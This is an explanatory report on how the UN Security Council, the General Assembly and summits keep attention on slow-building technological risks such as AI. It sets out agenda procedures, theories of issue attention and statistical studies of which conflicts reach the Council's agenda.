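# How international bodies keep attention on slow-building technological risks, and what this means for AI

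## What does it mean for a risk to be on an international body's agenda?

A slow-building technological risk is a danger that grows over years and whose worst harm may arrive before any event compels governments to respond. The thinning of the ozone layer is a familiar example: for decades, gases from refrigerators and spray cans destroyed ozone high in the atmosphere, and the skin cancers that follow from the extra ultraviolet light take years to appear. Artificial intelligence (AI) may be another, because its effects on security may become plain only once the systems are in wide use and harder to contain, as Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) argues. (Security Council Report is a research organisation in New York that follows the work of the UN Security Council.)

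Slow-building technological risks cross borders, so governments take them to international bodies. The main ones here are the Security Council, which has primary responsibility for international peace and security, the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states sit, and summits that individual governments offer to host. Each has far more subjects than it has time to discuss. A subject often gets several meetings in a short period and then little attention, while the danger keeps growing. People use the phrase "on the agenda" loosely, so finding out what keeps governments' attention on a subject for longer requires using the phrase carefully.

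### The list, the attention and the decision

At the UN Security Council, "agenda" can mean either the items that members adopt at the start of a formal meeting or all the matters before the Council, as Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council Handbook* explains. Both are written lists. Political scientists use the word differently. *Selective Attention* (Lundgren and Klamberg 2022), a study of which wars the Council discusses, adopts John Kingdon's definition of an agenda as the set of subjects to which a body is "paying some serious attention at any given time". This section uses "agenda" in Kingdon's sense and "formal agenda" for the written lists.

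A subject can be on the UN Security Council's list and get no attention. In February 2025 the list still included the Hyderabad question, about a princely state that India took over in 1948, though the Council had last discussed it in May 1949. Conversely, Sri Lanka's civil war never reached the formal agenda between 1989 and 2019, as Lundgren and Klamberg point out, but Council members discussed it in a closed, informal setting in early 2009.

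Attention also does not always lead to a decision. Lundgren and Klamberg treat a place on the agenda as necessary for action but not sufficient. In 2025, for example, some Security Council members worked for months towards a formal text on the civil war in Myanmar, but China and Russia resisted. Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) records only a single press statement for the whole year.

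### Who decides what the Security Council discusses

The Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent and hold a veto: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms, five of them each year. A subject that is on the agenda because of one elected member's support therefore has that support for at most two years.

The presidency of the UN Security Council passes to a new member each month, in English alphabetical order of country names, so an elected member holds it once or twice in a term. The president approves the draft agenda for each meeting and plans the month. Much of that plan is already set, because the Secretariat works out in advance which peacekeeping mandates will expire and which reports are due. The president then adds events of its own choosing, which diplomats call signature events. New themes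 usually reach the Council this way.

Emergencies take up much of the Security Council's remaining time. The Council held 139 unscheduled meetings in 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Urges Deeper Analysis of Inaction in Security Council Annual Report*. A slow-building danger seldom prompts an emergency meeting, so it needs either a deadline the Council has already put in writing or a president willing to give it a day of the month.

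### Nine votes for a meeting, a veto over a resolution

Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a procedural decision needs nine votes out of fifteen, and permanent members cannot veto it. Any other decision needs nine votes and no vote against from a permanent member. If a permanent member abstains, the decision can still pass.

Whether the UN Security Council discusses something is a procedural matter, so permanent members cannot veto the decision. Every formal meeting begins by adopting its agenda, normally without a vote. If a member objects, the whole Council must vote, because the president cannot settle the question alone. *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, a manual by Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws, traces this practice to the Council's early decades. In principle, a permanent member could once get round the rule by vetoing the decision to treat the question as procedural, then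 vetoing the question itself. Nobody has used this "double veto" since 1959 because of an informal agreement among the five permanent members.

Open disputes over the Security Council's agenda are uncommon, though they have become more frequent. Sievers and Daws, in *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000*, counted 32 procedural votes up to August 2025, 19 of them on adopting an agenda. In January 2022 the United States asked for a public meeting on the Russian troops massing at Ukraine's border. Russia objected but lost the vote ten to two, with three abstentions, and the meeting went ahead. Russia could have vetoed a resolution on the same subject, but the veto does not apply to procedural votes.

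The nine votes can still be hard to get. In March 2018, a proposed briefing on Syria by the UN's human rights chief got eight, and the formal meeting collapsed. In March 2024, Russia wanted a meeting to mark 25 years since NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. Nobody voted against it, but it failed because only three members voted in favour and twelve abstained, which on a procedural question has the same effect as voting against.

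Winning the vote one year also does not guarantee a meeting the next. The Council met on human rights in North Korea every year from 2014 to 2017, each time after China lost a procedural vote. It did not hold another formal meeting on the subject until August 2023.

The veto blocks more draft resolutions than the record of vetoes suggests, because members often drop a draft when a permanent member lets them know it would vote against it. Security Council Report's handbook calls this a "hidden" or "pocket" veto, and it generally leaves no public trace.

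### Kinds of meeting and kinds of text

The Council normally holds formal meetings in public in its chamber. In an open debate, countries outside the Council can ask to speak, so the Council usually uses this format to discuss themes. In a briefing, UN officials or invited experts present a subject and the fifteen members respond.

The Council's informal meetings leave no official record. Members hold closed consultations among themselves. They also hold informal interactive dialogues, which are closed meetings chaired by the president where members talk to an outside government or organisation. The Council first used this format in February 2009, when the African Union and the Arab League wanted to discuss the international arrest warrant for Sudan's president and some members would not agree to a formal meeting. In 2025 the Council held 255 formal meetings, 115 closed consultations and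 eight informal interactive dialogues.

Any member of the Security Council can call an Arria-formula meeting, and because it is not a formal meeting, other members cannot block it with a procedural vote. The format is named after Diego Arria, Venezuela's ambassador, who in March 1992 wanted his colleagues to hear a Bosnian Croat priest's account of the war in Bosnia. No existing format allowed such a private briefing, so he invited them to coffee in the delegates' lounge. In 2018, after a procedural vote blocked the human rights chief's formal briefing on Syria, he immediately gave it at a hastily arranged Arria-formula meeting. Members may stay away from these meetings, which cannot adopt anything, but new subjects still often start there. Security Council Report counted 23 thematic meetings on technology from 2016 to 2025, and nearly two-thirds of them were Arria-formula meetings.

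The Security Council's texts differ in authority and in how much agreement they need. A resolution is the strongest and can create a mission, impose sanctions or instruct the Secretary-General to report by a given date. A presidential statement is also a formal decision but ranks below a resolution. It requires the consent of all fifteen members, so a single elected member can block it. A press statement needs the same unanimity but is not a formal decision.

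| What a member wants | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Arria-formula meeting | One member willing to convene it |
| Formal meeting | No objection, or nine votes if there is one; no veto |
| Resolution | Nine votes, and no permanent member voting against |
| Presidential statement | Consent of all fifteen members |
| Press statement | Consent of all fifteen members |

The UN Security Council is adopting fewer texts of every kind. Security Council Report counts 44 resolutions in 2025, the fewest since 1991. It also counts eight presidential statements, compared with an average of 22 a year from 2011 to 2020. A long gap since the last text on a theme may therefore reflect this general decline as much as a loss of interest in the theme.

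Some themes, such as climate or "women, peace and security", also have an informal expert group of diplomats from Security Council members. The group meets regularly between formal decisions and briefs members before they decide on particular countries.

### The list of matters of which the Council is "seized"

The UN Security Council is "seized" of a matter from the time it adopts the matter as an agenda item at a formal meeting until it has finished with it. The Secretary-General sends members a weekly summary of these items. The first summary dates from April 1946, and for the next sixty years the Council had no regular way to remove inactive items, so they piled up.

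The UN Security Council introduced a rule for deleting inactive items from its list in 2006. The rule originally applied to items not discussed for five years, and the Council cut this to three years in 2008. The current version is in the Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024). At the start of each year the Council reviews the list, and the January summary identifies any item that it has not considered at a formal meeting in the preceding three calendar years. These items are deleted from the first summary in March unless a UN member state, whether or not it sits on the Council, asks the president by the end of February to keep them. A request keeps an item on the list for one more year, unless the Council decides otherwise, and the state can then ask again. The Council can still return to a deleted subject later.

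Suppose the Council last formally discussed an item in June 2025. If it did not formally discuss the item again in 2026, 2027 or 2028, the January 2029 summary would mark it for deletion, and the item would come off the list that March. One meeting can therefore keep a subject on the list for almost four years.

The United Nations' *Summary statement by the Secretary-General* (2025), from early February of that year, gives an idea of how many items on the Security Council's list are still discussed. The Council had considered 51 items at a formal meeting since the start of 2022 and had not considered another 14. Those 14 included Hyderabad and the India-Pakistan question, which last came up in 1965. Items that old can only have stayed on the list because some state keeps writing in to retain them, so their presence is evidence of very little beyond one government's persistence.

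### The catch-all item

The same list has no entry for climate change, pandemics, cyber security or AI, although the Council has held formal meetings on all of them, because the Council now groups most themes under one broad item. By the mid-2000s, Council presidents were holding more and more thematic debates, each under a new item. In many cases the Council never met on the theme again, but the item stayed on the list until it reached the time limit. In June 2007, under Belgium's presidency, the Council held a debate on natural resources and conflict under a new and very broad item, "Maintenance of international peace and security". *Use of the 'umbrella' item 'Maintenance of international peace and security'* (Sievers and Daws, 2022) describes an informal understanding that the themes the Council took up most regularly would keep their own items and nearly everything else would go under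 the umbrella item.

Children and armed conflict, the protection of civilians, small arms, terrorism, and women, peace and security all kept their own items on the Security Council's agenda. Sievers and Daws sort the themes discussed under the umbrella item into 26 categories, including climate, pandemics, cyber security, technology, culture, corruption and mine action. The president who calls the meeting usually adds a sub-item naming the topic and a concept note. Because each president chooses new wording for the sub-item, even specialists find it hard to trace how often the Council has discussed a given theme. The number of meetings under the umbrella item has risen since 2007, as elected members wanted signature events and the permanent members, who had doubted the value of thematic debates, began to hold their own.

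This arrangement affects whether themes keep the Council's attention, in a way its designers probably did not intend. If a theme has its own item and the Council neglects it for three years, a public document records the lapse, and any of the 193 member states can step in. A theme under the umbrella item can go unmentioned for a decade without any notice, because the Council uses the umbrella item all the time and it never comes near deletion.

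A theme discussed under an umbrella agenda item can still have a regular timetable. Youth, peace and security has no item of its own, but a December 2025 resolution provides for open debates on the Secretary-General's reports on the theme, which are submitted every two years. Technology has neither its own item nor a reporting cycle. Security Council Report gives this as one reason why the Council's engagement with technology has been sporadic, varying with the priorities of whoever holds the presidency.

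### The General Assembly and summits outside the UN

The General Assembly meets in annual sessions, where each country has one vote and none has a veto. Its resolutions commonly end by placing the item on the provisional agenda of a later session and asking the Secretary-General for a report in time for it. This gives delegates a scheduled time and a document to discuss, and the next resolution can repeat both instructions. For example, in 1998 Russia introduced a resolution on information security that asked the Secretary-General to report on governments' views. The item has remained on the Assembly's agenda ever since, with periodic reports from the Secretary-General, even in years when few foreign ministers gave the subject much thought.

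The UN General Assembly takes up these subjects regularly, but its resolutions on them are recommendations. The Security Council's decisions have more authority because UN members agree, under Article 25 of the Charter, to carry them out.

Summits outside the UN can attract presidents and prime ministers, which a routine Assembly item rarely does. They normally have no charter, standing secretariat or list of pending business, so each one depends on a government volunteering to host and pay for it. Barack Obama started the Nuclear Security Summits in Washington in 2010, and South Korea and the Netherlands hosted the next two. The fourth and final summit was in Washington in 2016, Obama's last full year in office.

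## Why does attention to slow-building risks rise and fall?

Governments sometimes drop a subject they recently called urgent because their leader changes, as at the end of the Nuclear Security Summits, but attention also falls when the same people stay in charge. Scholars have tried to explain this since the 1970s, mostly by studying the United States.

Three theories have had the most influence. Anthony Downs argued that the public tires of a problem once it learns what solving it would require. John Kingdon thought that a problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics seldom come together, and only briefly when they do. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones pointed to how little officials can attend to at once and how much effort any decision takes. The theories overlap, but they lead to different advice on how to keep governments' attention on a danger.

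### Downs: the public loses interest

The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, asked how long Americans' sudden concern about pollution would last. Concern had grown much faster than the environment itself had changed, so he looked for the cause in the way the public and the media treat problems. He described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. **Pre-problem.** A bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public takes little notice.
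2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Often after dramatic events, the public becomes frightened and also confident that society can solve the problem fairly quickly.
3. **Realising the cost.** People learn that a solution would take a lot of money and large sacrifices, partly because many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. Cars cause smog, for example, but millions of people like driving.
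4. **Gradual decline.** Some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the subject because it threatens them, and others get bored. By this time another issue is usually entering the second stage.
5. **Post-problem.** The issue gets little attention, with occasional revivals.

Public health specialists complain of a similar pattern in pandemics, which they call "panic and neglect".

The fifth stage differs from the first because the government may have created agencies and programmes while interest was high. Downs thought that these almost always persist and often have some effect. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government set up in the 1960s for its "War on Poverty". However, Congress replaced the office in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981. Some programmes that began under the office, such as Head Start for young children, still exist.

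Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle, and that these generally have three features to some degree. Most people do not suffer from the problem themselves (he estimated that usually under 15 per cent do). The arrangements that cause the suffering also benefit a majority or a powerful minority. The problem is not exciting, or no longer is. For example, public interest in the causes of the American urban riots of the 1960s fell sharply once television stopped showing riots every night.

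A slow-building technological risk fits these conditions better than most of Downs's examples do. Hardly anyone suffers from it before the worst harm arrives. The technology is widely used because people profit from it or find it convenient. News outlets also have little to show when the danger rises gradually.

Downs thought that conditions are usually far worse before the public discovers a problem than by the time people take an interest. A slow-building risk, by contrast, may still be growing in the fourth stage, when the public loses interest, so attention can fall while the need for it is rising.

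Downs acknowledged that a new technology can sometimes remove part of a problem with no loss to anyone except higher monetary costs. Where a cheap substitute exists, the third stage should be less discouraging, and governments may solve the problem before interest fades.

Downs relied on his own impressions rather than measurements. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looked for the pattern in the history of US federal agencies. It lists 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, sorted by policy area. Most areas had a clear peak decade, and the peaks came at different times. Two-thirds of the changes in environmental agencies, for instance, fell in the 1970s (counted as including the first years of the 1980s).

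Activity dropped after each peak but stayed above its earlier level. In areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, it was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before. Defence had 13 changes in the 1930s, 250 in the 1940s, and 81, 29 and 38 in the next three decades. This supports Downs's claim that a problem which has once had the public's attention gets more of it afterwards than a problem nobody has discovered. But the federal government grew over the period, which may account for part of the rise. Reorganising an agency is also a rough sign of political interest, since officials sometimes move offices around without changing the work those offices do.

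Applying Downs to international bodies takes some care, because he was explaining shifts in the American public's attention, and diplomats do not need a subject to be entertaining. But diplomats answer to governments that care about public opinion, and those governments decide which subjects justify sending a foreign minister to a UN meeting in New York.

### Kingdon: three streams and a short window

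The American political scientist John Kingdon wanted to know why some subjects became important when others of equal merit did not. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he held 247 interviews with officials and others who shaped health and transport policy in Washington.

He concluded that three largely independent processes run in parallel, and called them streams. The textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* treats them as conditions an idea must meet before it gains traction.

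In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they ought to act on, perhaps because a measurement changes, a disaster happens or people complain about an existing programme. In the policy stream, specialists draft and criticise proposals, often for years, and those that look workable and acceptable survive. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, the public mood and pressure from organised interests.

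Kingdon called the occasional moments when the streams meet "policy windows". Someone has to use them, and he called the people who do "policy entrepreneurs". They put time and reputation into a proposal and wait for a chance to attach it to a problem that politicians want to solve. Windows close quickly. The event fades from the news, a sympathetic minister moves on, or officials feel they have dealt with the matter by taking some action. Sometimes nobody has a proposal ready while the window is open.

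The response to the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 shows why preparation matters. The attacks led to many changes in American security policy, but Joly and Richter (2022) point out in *The calm before the storm* that people had already been discussing many of those changes. The attacks created an opportunity to adopt them.

Some policy windows open on a schedule. Budgets are set every year and laws with expiry dates come up for renewal, so supporters of a proposal know when officials will have to look at the subject again. At the UN Security Council, emergencies open some windows without warning, while expiring mandates and each member's turn in the presidency open others on known dates.

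On Kingdon's account, slow-building risks are weak in the problem stream because there is no disaster to point to. People who want action on them have to rely on measurements, which somebody has to keep taking and publishing. The policy stream may also contain few proposals if specialists agree that a danger exists but have not worked out what they want governments to do.

Kingdon's theory has been easier to illustrate than to test. After a decision, one can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and some helpful politics, but it is much harder to predict when these streams will meet. Kingdon himself thought chance played a large part, and *The politics of agenda setting at the global level*, a study of the International Labour Organization's campaign for "decent work", takes up his remark that agenda-setting has a "random character". If he is right, nobody can plan for a particular policy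 window, and the sensible course is to have a proposal ready and someone in place to push it.

### Baumgartner and Jones: long calm, then sudden change

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why most public policy hardly changes from one year to the next, yet some changes are enormous. They called this pattern "punctuated equilibrium", a term from palaeontology, where Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould had argued that species stay much the same for long periods and then change rapidly.

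The theory begins with limited attention. Governments receive far more information than their decision-makers have the time and concentration to use. In *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, Beyer, Breunig and Radojevic explain that governments cope by handing most subjects to small groups of officials, legislators and interest groups, which can work on many problems at the same time. The leaders at the top can't do this and tend to take up big issues one after another.

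Most of the time, the small group keeps policy steady. Its members share an understanding of the problem, make minor adjustments and resist outsiders who want something different. Baumgartner and Jones called this negative feedback, because the system counteracts disturbances. Occasionally a shock or a new way of describing the problem attracts people from outside the group. They take the subject to other committees, courts or levels of government, and each new participant draws in more. This is positive feedback, and policy can then change a great deal in a short time.

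Later work added institutional friction, meaning the difficulty of turning information into a decision. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) illustrates this with US Social Security, the public pension system. Congress expanded the system in 1939 and then made only two very minor adjustments before 1950, although two presidents asked for reform and members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. In 1950, Congress raised benefits by 77 per cent and greatly increased the number of people covered. Real spending grew by 25 per cent in the following fiscal year and 37 per cent in the one after.

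The same rules explain both the delay and the size of the change. Jones and colleagues compare the process to an earthquake. Friction holds two plates of the earth's crust together while pressure builds, and when they slip, they slip a long way. In a legislature, a proposal needs a coalition large enough to overcome every point at which opponents can stop it. Modest pressure cannot produce such a coalition, and by the time pressure is strong enough, a backlog of changes has built up.

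Suppose that evidence of a danger adds one unit of pressure a year, and that a committee acts once there is enough pressure to reach agreement. If agreement takes two units, the committee makes a small change every other year. If it takes ten, the committee does nothing for a decade and then makes one change five times as large. Over twenty years, the two committees respond to the same total pressure, but if the worst harm arrives in the eighth year, only the first will have done anything about it. This delay is the main reason why friction, the difficulty of reaching agreement, matters for slow-building risks.

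Friction may not be the only cause of sudden change. Politicians and journalists also copy each other, so a little attention can grow quickly without any build-up of pressure. Vliegenthart and Walgrave looked for both mechanisms in Belgian parliamentary questions and media coverage in the 1990s and found that each contributed independently. Diplomats might copy each other too. Once several governments have held a meeting on a new subject, others may want their own, whether or not the danger has grown.

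### How to measure sudden change

Researchers test the theory of punctuated equilibrium by collecting many yearly changes in attention or policy and looking at how their sizes are distributed. If a government responded smoothly to many separate pieces of information, the sizes should roughly follow a bell-shaped normal distribution, with many moderate changes and very few extreme ones. If the theory is right, there should be more tiny changes and more huge ones than in a normal distribution, and fewer moderate ones.

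Kurtosis measures this. It is the average of the fourth powers of the values' distances from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

If ten yearly changes are −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 20 percentage points, their mean is 2 and their distances from it are −4, −3, −3, −2, −2, −2, −1, −1, 0 and 18. The squares of these distances average 37.2, which is the variance. Their fourth powers average 10,544.4. Dividing that by the variance squared gives a kurtosis of about 7.6.

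The one big jump supplies over 99 per cent of the total of the fourth powers. If the last value were 3 instead of 20, the kurtosis would be about 2.4. Kurtosis therefore depends heavily on a few extreme years. It also depends on the amount of data, and with ten values it cannot go above about 8.1, however large the jump. Many researchers therefore prefer L-kurtosis, a related measure that does not raise distances to the fourth power and is more reliable in small samples. A normal distribution has an L-kurtosis of 0.123.

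Jones and colleagues calculated ordinary kurtosis for a wide range of American data, mostly from the 1940s to the 1990s. They expected it to rise with the difficulty of making a decision, and broadly it did.

| What changed | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Stock market prices (daily) | 7.6 |
| *New York Times* stories, by topic | 10.2 |
| President's executive orders, by topic | 9.8 |
| Laws enacted, by topic | 23.8 |
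| House hearings, by topic | 29.3 |
| Congressional budget authority, by category | 85.3 |

The ordering is imperfect. Laws scored lower than hearings, even though passing a law is harder than holding a hearing. Executive orders scored about as low as newspaper stories, perhaps because one person can issue them. But all the distributions were more punctuated than a normal distribution.

### The test on international organisations

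*Stability and change in international policy-making* (Lundgren, Squatrito and Tallberg, 2017) was the first comparative test of the theory on international organisations. The 2016 draft by Lundgren, Squatrito and colleagues describes the method in full. It covers 18,523 decisions made between 1980 and 2015 by the African Union, the European Union, the Organization of American States, the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation and the UN. For the UN, they used General Assembly resolutions and report that the results also hold for the Security Council.

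The researchers listed keywords for each of 16 topics, such as human rights, security and the environment, and a computer program assigned each decision to the topic whose keywords fitted it best. To check the results, the researchers coded by hand the decisions from five randomly chosen years for every organisation except the UN. On average, the two methods' figures for a topic's share of the decisions were within five percentage points of each other in 78 per cent of cases.

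They then calculated each topic's share of an organisation's decisions in each year, and the percentage change in that share from the previous year. A topic that went from 2 to 6 per cent of decisions scored +200, and one that disappeared scored −100. Small topics can have very large percentage changes, so they kept the five largest topics for each organisation and combined the rest under "Other". That left slightly more than 200 yearly changes per organisation.

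| Organisation | Kurtosis | L-kurtosis | Friction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 14.1 | 0.228 | 4 |
| Organization of American States | 8.5 | 0.301 | 6 |
| African Union | 13.5 | 0.305 | 8 |
| Organisation of Islamic Cooperation | 29.7 | 0.345 | 11 |
| United Nations | 99.2 | 0.355 | 13 |
| Normal distribution | 3 | 0.123 | n/a |

All five agendas were punctuated, meaning that attention mostly changed little but occasionally shifted sharply. Organisations with higher friction scores tended to have more punctuated agendas, as measured by L-kurtosis (correlation 0.93). The friction score adds up each organisation's rank on three features: how much agreement its rules require, how many members it has, and how much those members differ in wealth, size, political system and culture. The link was clearer for the number of members and the differences among them than for voting rules.

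A correlation across five organisations is thin evidence, so the study also compared periods within each one. The UN's L-kurtosis was 0.46 up to the end of the Cold War in 1991 and 0.22 afterwards. Membership cannot explain the improvement, since the UN gained more than 30 members after 1990. Better agreement among states is the more likely reason. If so, the worse relations between the major powers in the 2020s should bring back long silences and sudden bursts of attention. The African Union also became smoother after its 2002 reorganisation, with its L-kurtosis falling from 0.39 to 0.20, while the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation's rose from 0.21 to 0.41 as it took in new members.

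The Organization of American States is harder to explain this way. Its members had become more alike politically, which should have smoothed its agenda, but its score rose slightly after 1994. Lundgren and colleagues attribute the rise to new disagreements over trade and relations with the United States. They may be right, but an explanation made after seeing the result is weaker support than a prediction made beforehand.

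Lundgren, Squatrito and colleagues (2023) support the main finding in a larger study, *Introducing the Intergovernmental Policy Output Dataset (IPOD)*, which covers 13 organisations and 36,987 decisions. This time people coded every decision, and the team used Security Council resolutions and presidential statements for the UN. The correlation between friction and punctuation was lower, at 0.73, but statistically significant. With 13 cases, the link is reasonably well supported, but it is still only a correlation.

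Neither study can show what happens to a single technological risk. Both count decisions, so they miss discussions that led to none. In the draft, science and technology made up 2 per cent of the UN's decisions, the environment 2 per cent, and health and social affairs 1 per cent, so all three were grouped under "Other". A surge of interest in one of these subjects could therefore cancel out a loss of interest in another. The studies do give good reason to expect bursts in international bodies, but finding out what keeps attention on a particular danger between bursts requires looking at individual cases.

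### The hype cycle, and three kinds of attention

People who write about technology often use another curve, the "hype cycle", which Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research and advisory company Gartner, introduced in 1995. In this cycle, expectations of a new technology rise to a "peak of inflated expectations", drop into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climb a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity", when the technology is in ordinary use.

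The blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), which reprints much of Downs's essay, calls his theory "not dissimilar" to Gartner's hype cycle. Both curves rise and fall, but Downs's follows worry over a problem and ends in relative neglect, while Fenn's curve for Gartner follows hopes for a product and ends in success.

The evidence for the hype cycle is much weaker than the evidence for punctuated equilibrium. The curve's vertical axis has no unit, and Gartner's analysts place each technology on it by judgement, so outsiders cannot check the curve against a series of measurements as Peters and Hogwood did with Downs's cycle. Failed technologies also tend to drop off later charts, which makes it look as if disappointment leads to recovery. The hype cycle fairly describes how some technologies have fared, but it gives no reason to expect interest in any particular one to fall or recover.

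It also conflates media interest, investment and diplomatic attention, which respond to different things. An editor can drop a subject within a day. Investors can sell within seconds, and because they care about expected profit, they may lose faith in a technology even as its dangers grow. Diplomats usually need other governments to agree before adding a subject to the agenda or removing it, which takes time. The fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 is therefore not, by itself, evidence that governments had lost interest in AI's risks.

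The three do influence one another. Peters and Hogwood found that governments created and changed agencies most during the peak of public concern or just after it, so official activity can outlast the headlines for a while. Official activity also affects news coverage. Jones and colleagues warn against treating the news as an outside pressure on governments, because journalists often report what policymakers are already doing. Coverage may therefore drop after a summit simply because the summit is over.

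### Which devices should keep attention going?

If Downs is right, more publicity will not do much once people have understood the costs. Supporters of a theme should use the enthusiastic stage to create something that runs without public interest, such as a secretariat or a standing mandate (an instruction to meet or report that continues until someone ends it). They could also attach the theme to whatever has replaced it, since Downs noticed that parts of a faded problem sometimes regain attention that way. At the Security Council, they might raise climate change in discussions of particular wars.

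Kingdon's theory gives more weight to scheduled dates and to people with proposals. A renewable mandate expires on a set date unless states renew it, so governments have to return to the subject even if nothing has happened. This only helps if someone has a proposal ready. Elected members of the UN Security Council leave after two years. Some make shared commitments, voluntarily promising to keep raising a theme during their terms. These should help by ensuring that a successor takes over the theme.

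Baumgartner and Jones give reason to expect the best results from small groups that can reach agreement easily. The Council's informal expert groups resemble the specialists they describe, who work on a subject while leaders are busy elsewhere. Such groups should produce steady attention and modest changes, and they may resist a bold proposal from outside. Forums that need everyone's consent should be quiet for years and then, on rare occasions, agree on something large.

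| Device | Downs | Kingdon | Baumgartner and Jones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature event | Fades with public interest | Useful if a proposal is ready | Little effect unless it draws in new participants |
| Standing mandate | Should outlast public interest | Keeps specialists at work but forces no decision | Hard to create, then hard to abolish |
| Renewable mandate | At risk if it falls due when interest is low | Opens a window on a known date | Must win agreement again each time |
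| Informal expert group | Should persist once it exists | Keeps proposals ready | Steady attention, small changes |
| Shared commitments | Weaken as interest fades | Supply new advocates | Help if they lower the cost of agreement |

The theories disagree most about mandates that expire unless renewed. By Kingdon's reasoning, the expiry date is an advantage because it forces a decision. On the friction account, it is a danger because a body that struggles to agree on anything new will also struggle to agree on a renewal. Friction instead protects a standing mandate, because its opponents have to build a coalition to end it.

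The most useful cases are therefore mandates that came up for renewal when few governments were interested. If states used the deadline to take the subject further, that supports Kingdon's argument. If they let the mandate lapse, or renewed it only in a weaker form, supporters of a slow-building risk would do better to hold out for a standing mandate at the start, even if it is narrower.

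## What gets an issue onto the Security Council's agenda?

Most statistical research on how the UN Security Council chooses its subjects is about wars. Researchers can list the armed conflicts in a given period and compare the ones the Council discussed with the rest. A list of slow-building dangers is much harder to draw up, because people disagree about what belongs on it. The studies of wars are therefore the best numerical evidence available, although some of their findings apply to slow-building risks much better than others.

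Many wars never come up at the Council's formal meetings. Lundgren and Klamberg found that only 43 of the 84 countries that had an armed conflict from 1989 to 2019 were discussed there. Sudan came up 244 times, while Sri Lanka's equally long and deadly civil war never did.

### How much the number of deaths matters

Lundgren and Klamberg compiled 905 records, one for each country and year in which fighting inside the country killed at least 25 people in battle, and compared them with the subjects of 5,830 formal Council meetings. They counted a country as on the agenda if the Council held at least one formal meeting about it that year. They used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant.

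The Council was more likely to discuss countries with more battle deaths, but the chance rose much more slowly than the death toll. It had about a 35 per cent chance of discussing a conflict that killed 25 people in a year, and around a 60 per cent chance of discussing an otherwise identical one that killed 25,000.

In some countries, the number of Council meetings closely followed the level of violence. Yemen's short civil war in 1994 killed an estimated 1,489 people in battle, and the number of meetings on Yemen rose that year and then fell with the violence. The Council held no meetings on Yemen in 2007 and fourteen in 2019, when the country was in a much larger war.

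Battle deaths had no statistically significant effect before 2005, but they did afterwards. In 2005 UN members endorsed the "Responsibility to Protect", the principle that other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. Lundgren and Klamberg had expected such norms to make the Council more responsive. But the numbers of refugees and of civilians killed in deliberate attacks, which should matter most under that principle, had no clear effect in either period. Lundgren and Klamberg conclude only that the Council now pays more attention to civil wars in general.

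Frederking and Patane (2017), in *Legitimacy and the UN Security Council Agenda*, counted the Council's meetings and resolutions on 40 conflicts between 1991 and 2013. Conflicts with more deaths and more refugees got more attention, while the permanent members' trade with the countries involved and arms sales to them made no significant difference. Frederking and Patane took this as evidence that the Council does its job fairly.

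Binder and Golub (2020), in *Civil Conflict and Agenda-Setting Speed in the United Nations Security Council*, point out that Frederking and Patane left out every conflict that never killed 1,000 people in a single year. This choice is open to criticism because diplomats cannot know when fighting breaks out whether it will get that bad. But Binder and Golub got much the same results when they repeated their own analysis without the smaller conflicts, so the omission may matter less than they feared.

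Binder and Golub studied how quickly civil conflicts reach the Council's agenda. They followed 276 episodes between 1990 and the end of 2016, each from when it passed 25 deaths a year until the Council first held a formal meeting on it or the violence died down. Just under 30 per cent got a meeting. The Council met on Libya in 2011 within six days of the uprising becoming an armed conflict, but took more than ten years to take up the civil conflict in Uganda.

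Binder and Golub use survival analysis to estimate the "hazard rate", the chance that a conflict still waiting for a meeting will get one at any given moment. They estimate that 212 more civilian deaths raise this rate by about 67 per cent. If a conflict had a 1 per cent chance of reaching the agenda each month, the chance that the Council would meet on it within three years would be about 30 per cent. With 212 more civilian deaths, the monthly chance would rise to 1.67 per cent and the three-year chance to about 45 per cent.

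Binder and Golub found that wars reach the agenda sooner when more civilians die, and that battle deaths make no significant difference. Lundgren and Klamberg found nearly the opposite, although civilian deaths did matter when they used the previous year's figure. A war's severity probably helps to bring it before the Council, but it is not clear which kind of death matters most.

### How the permanent members' interests matter

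The permanent members cannot veto a meeting, but Binder and Golub found that conflicts in which they had a stake reached the agenda much more slowly. The hazard rate was 80 per cent lower when a permanent member was a neighbour of the country at war. In the example above, that would reduce the three-year chance from 30 per cent to about 7 per cent. The rate was about 70 per cent lower when two or more permanent members were allied with the country. Binder and Golub think the permanent members try to keep the UN out of places they regard as their sphere of influence.

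Frederking and Patane found no such effect, and Lundgren and Klamberg offer a reason. Most earlier studies added up or averaged the interests of the five permanent members, which hides differences among them. When Lundgren and Klamberg looked at each member separately, they found that strong trade with the United States made a country less likely to come up at the Council, while strong trade with China made it more likely. Trade with the five as a group had no significant effect over the whole period, presumably in part because these effects cancelled out.

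Conflicts that involved Russian or Chinese interests seemed more likely to reach the agenda. Countries with foreign policies close to Russia's were more likely to come up, especially former Soviet republics in the 1990s. The interests of France and the United Kingdom had no clear effect.

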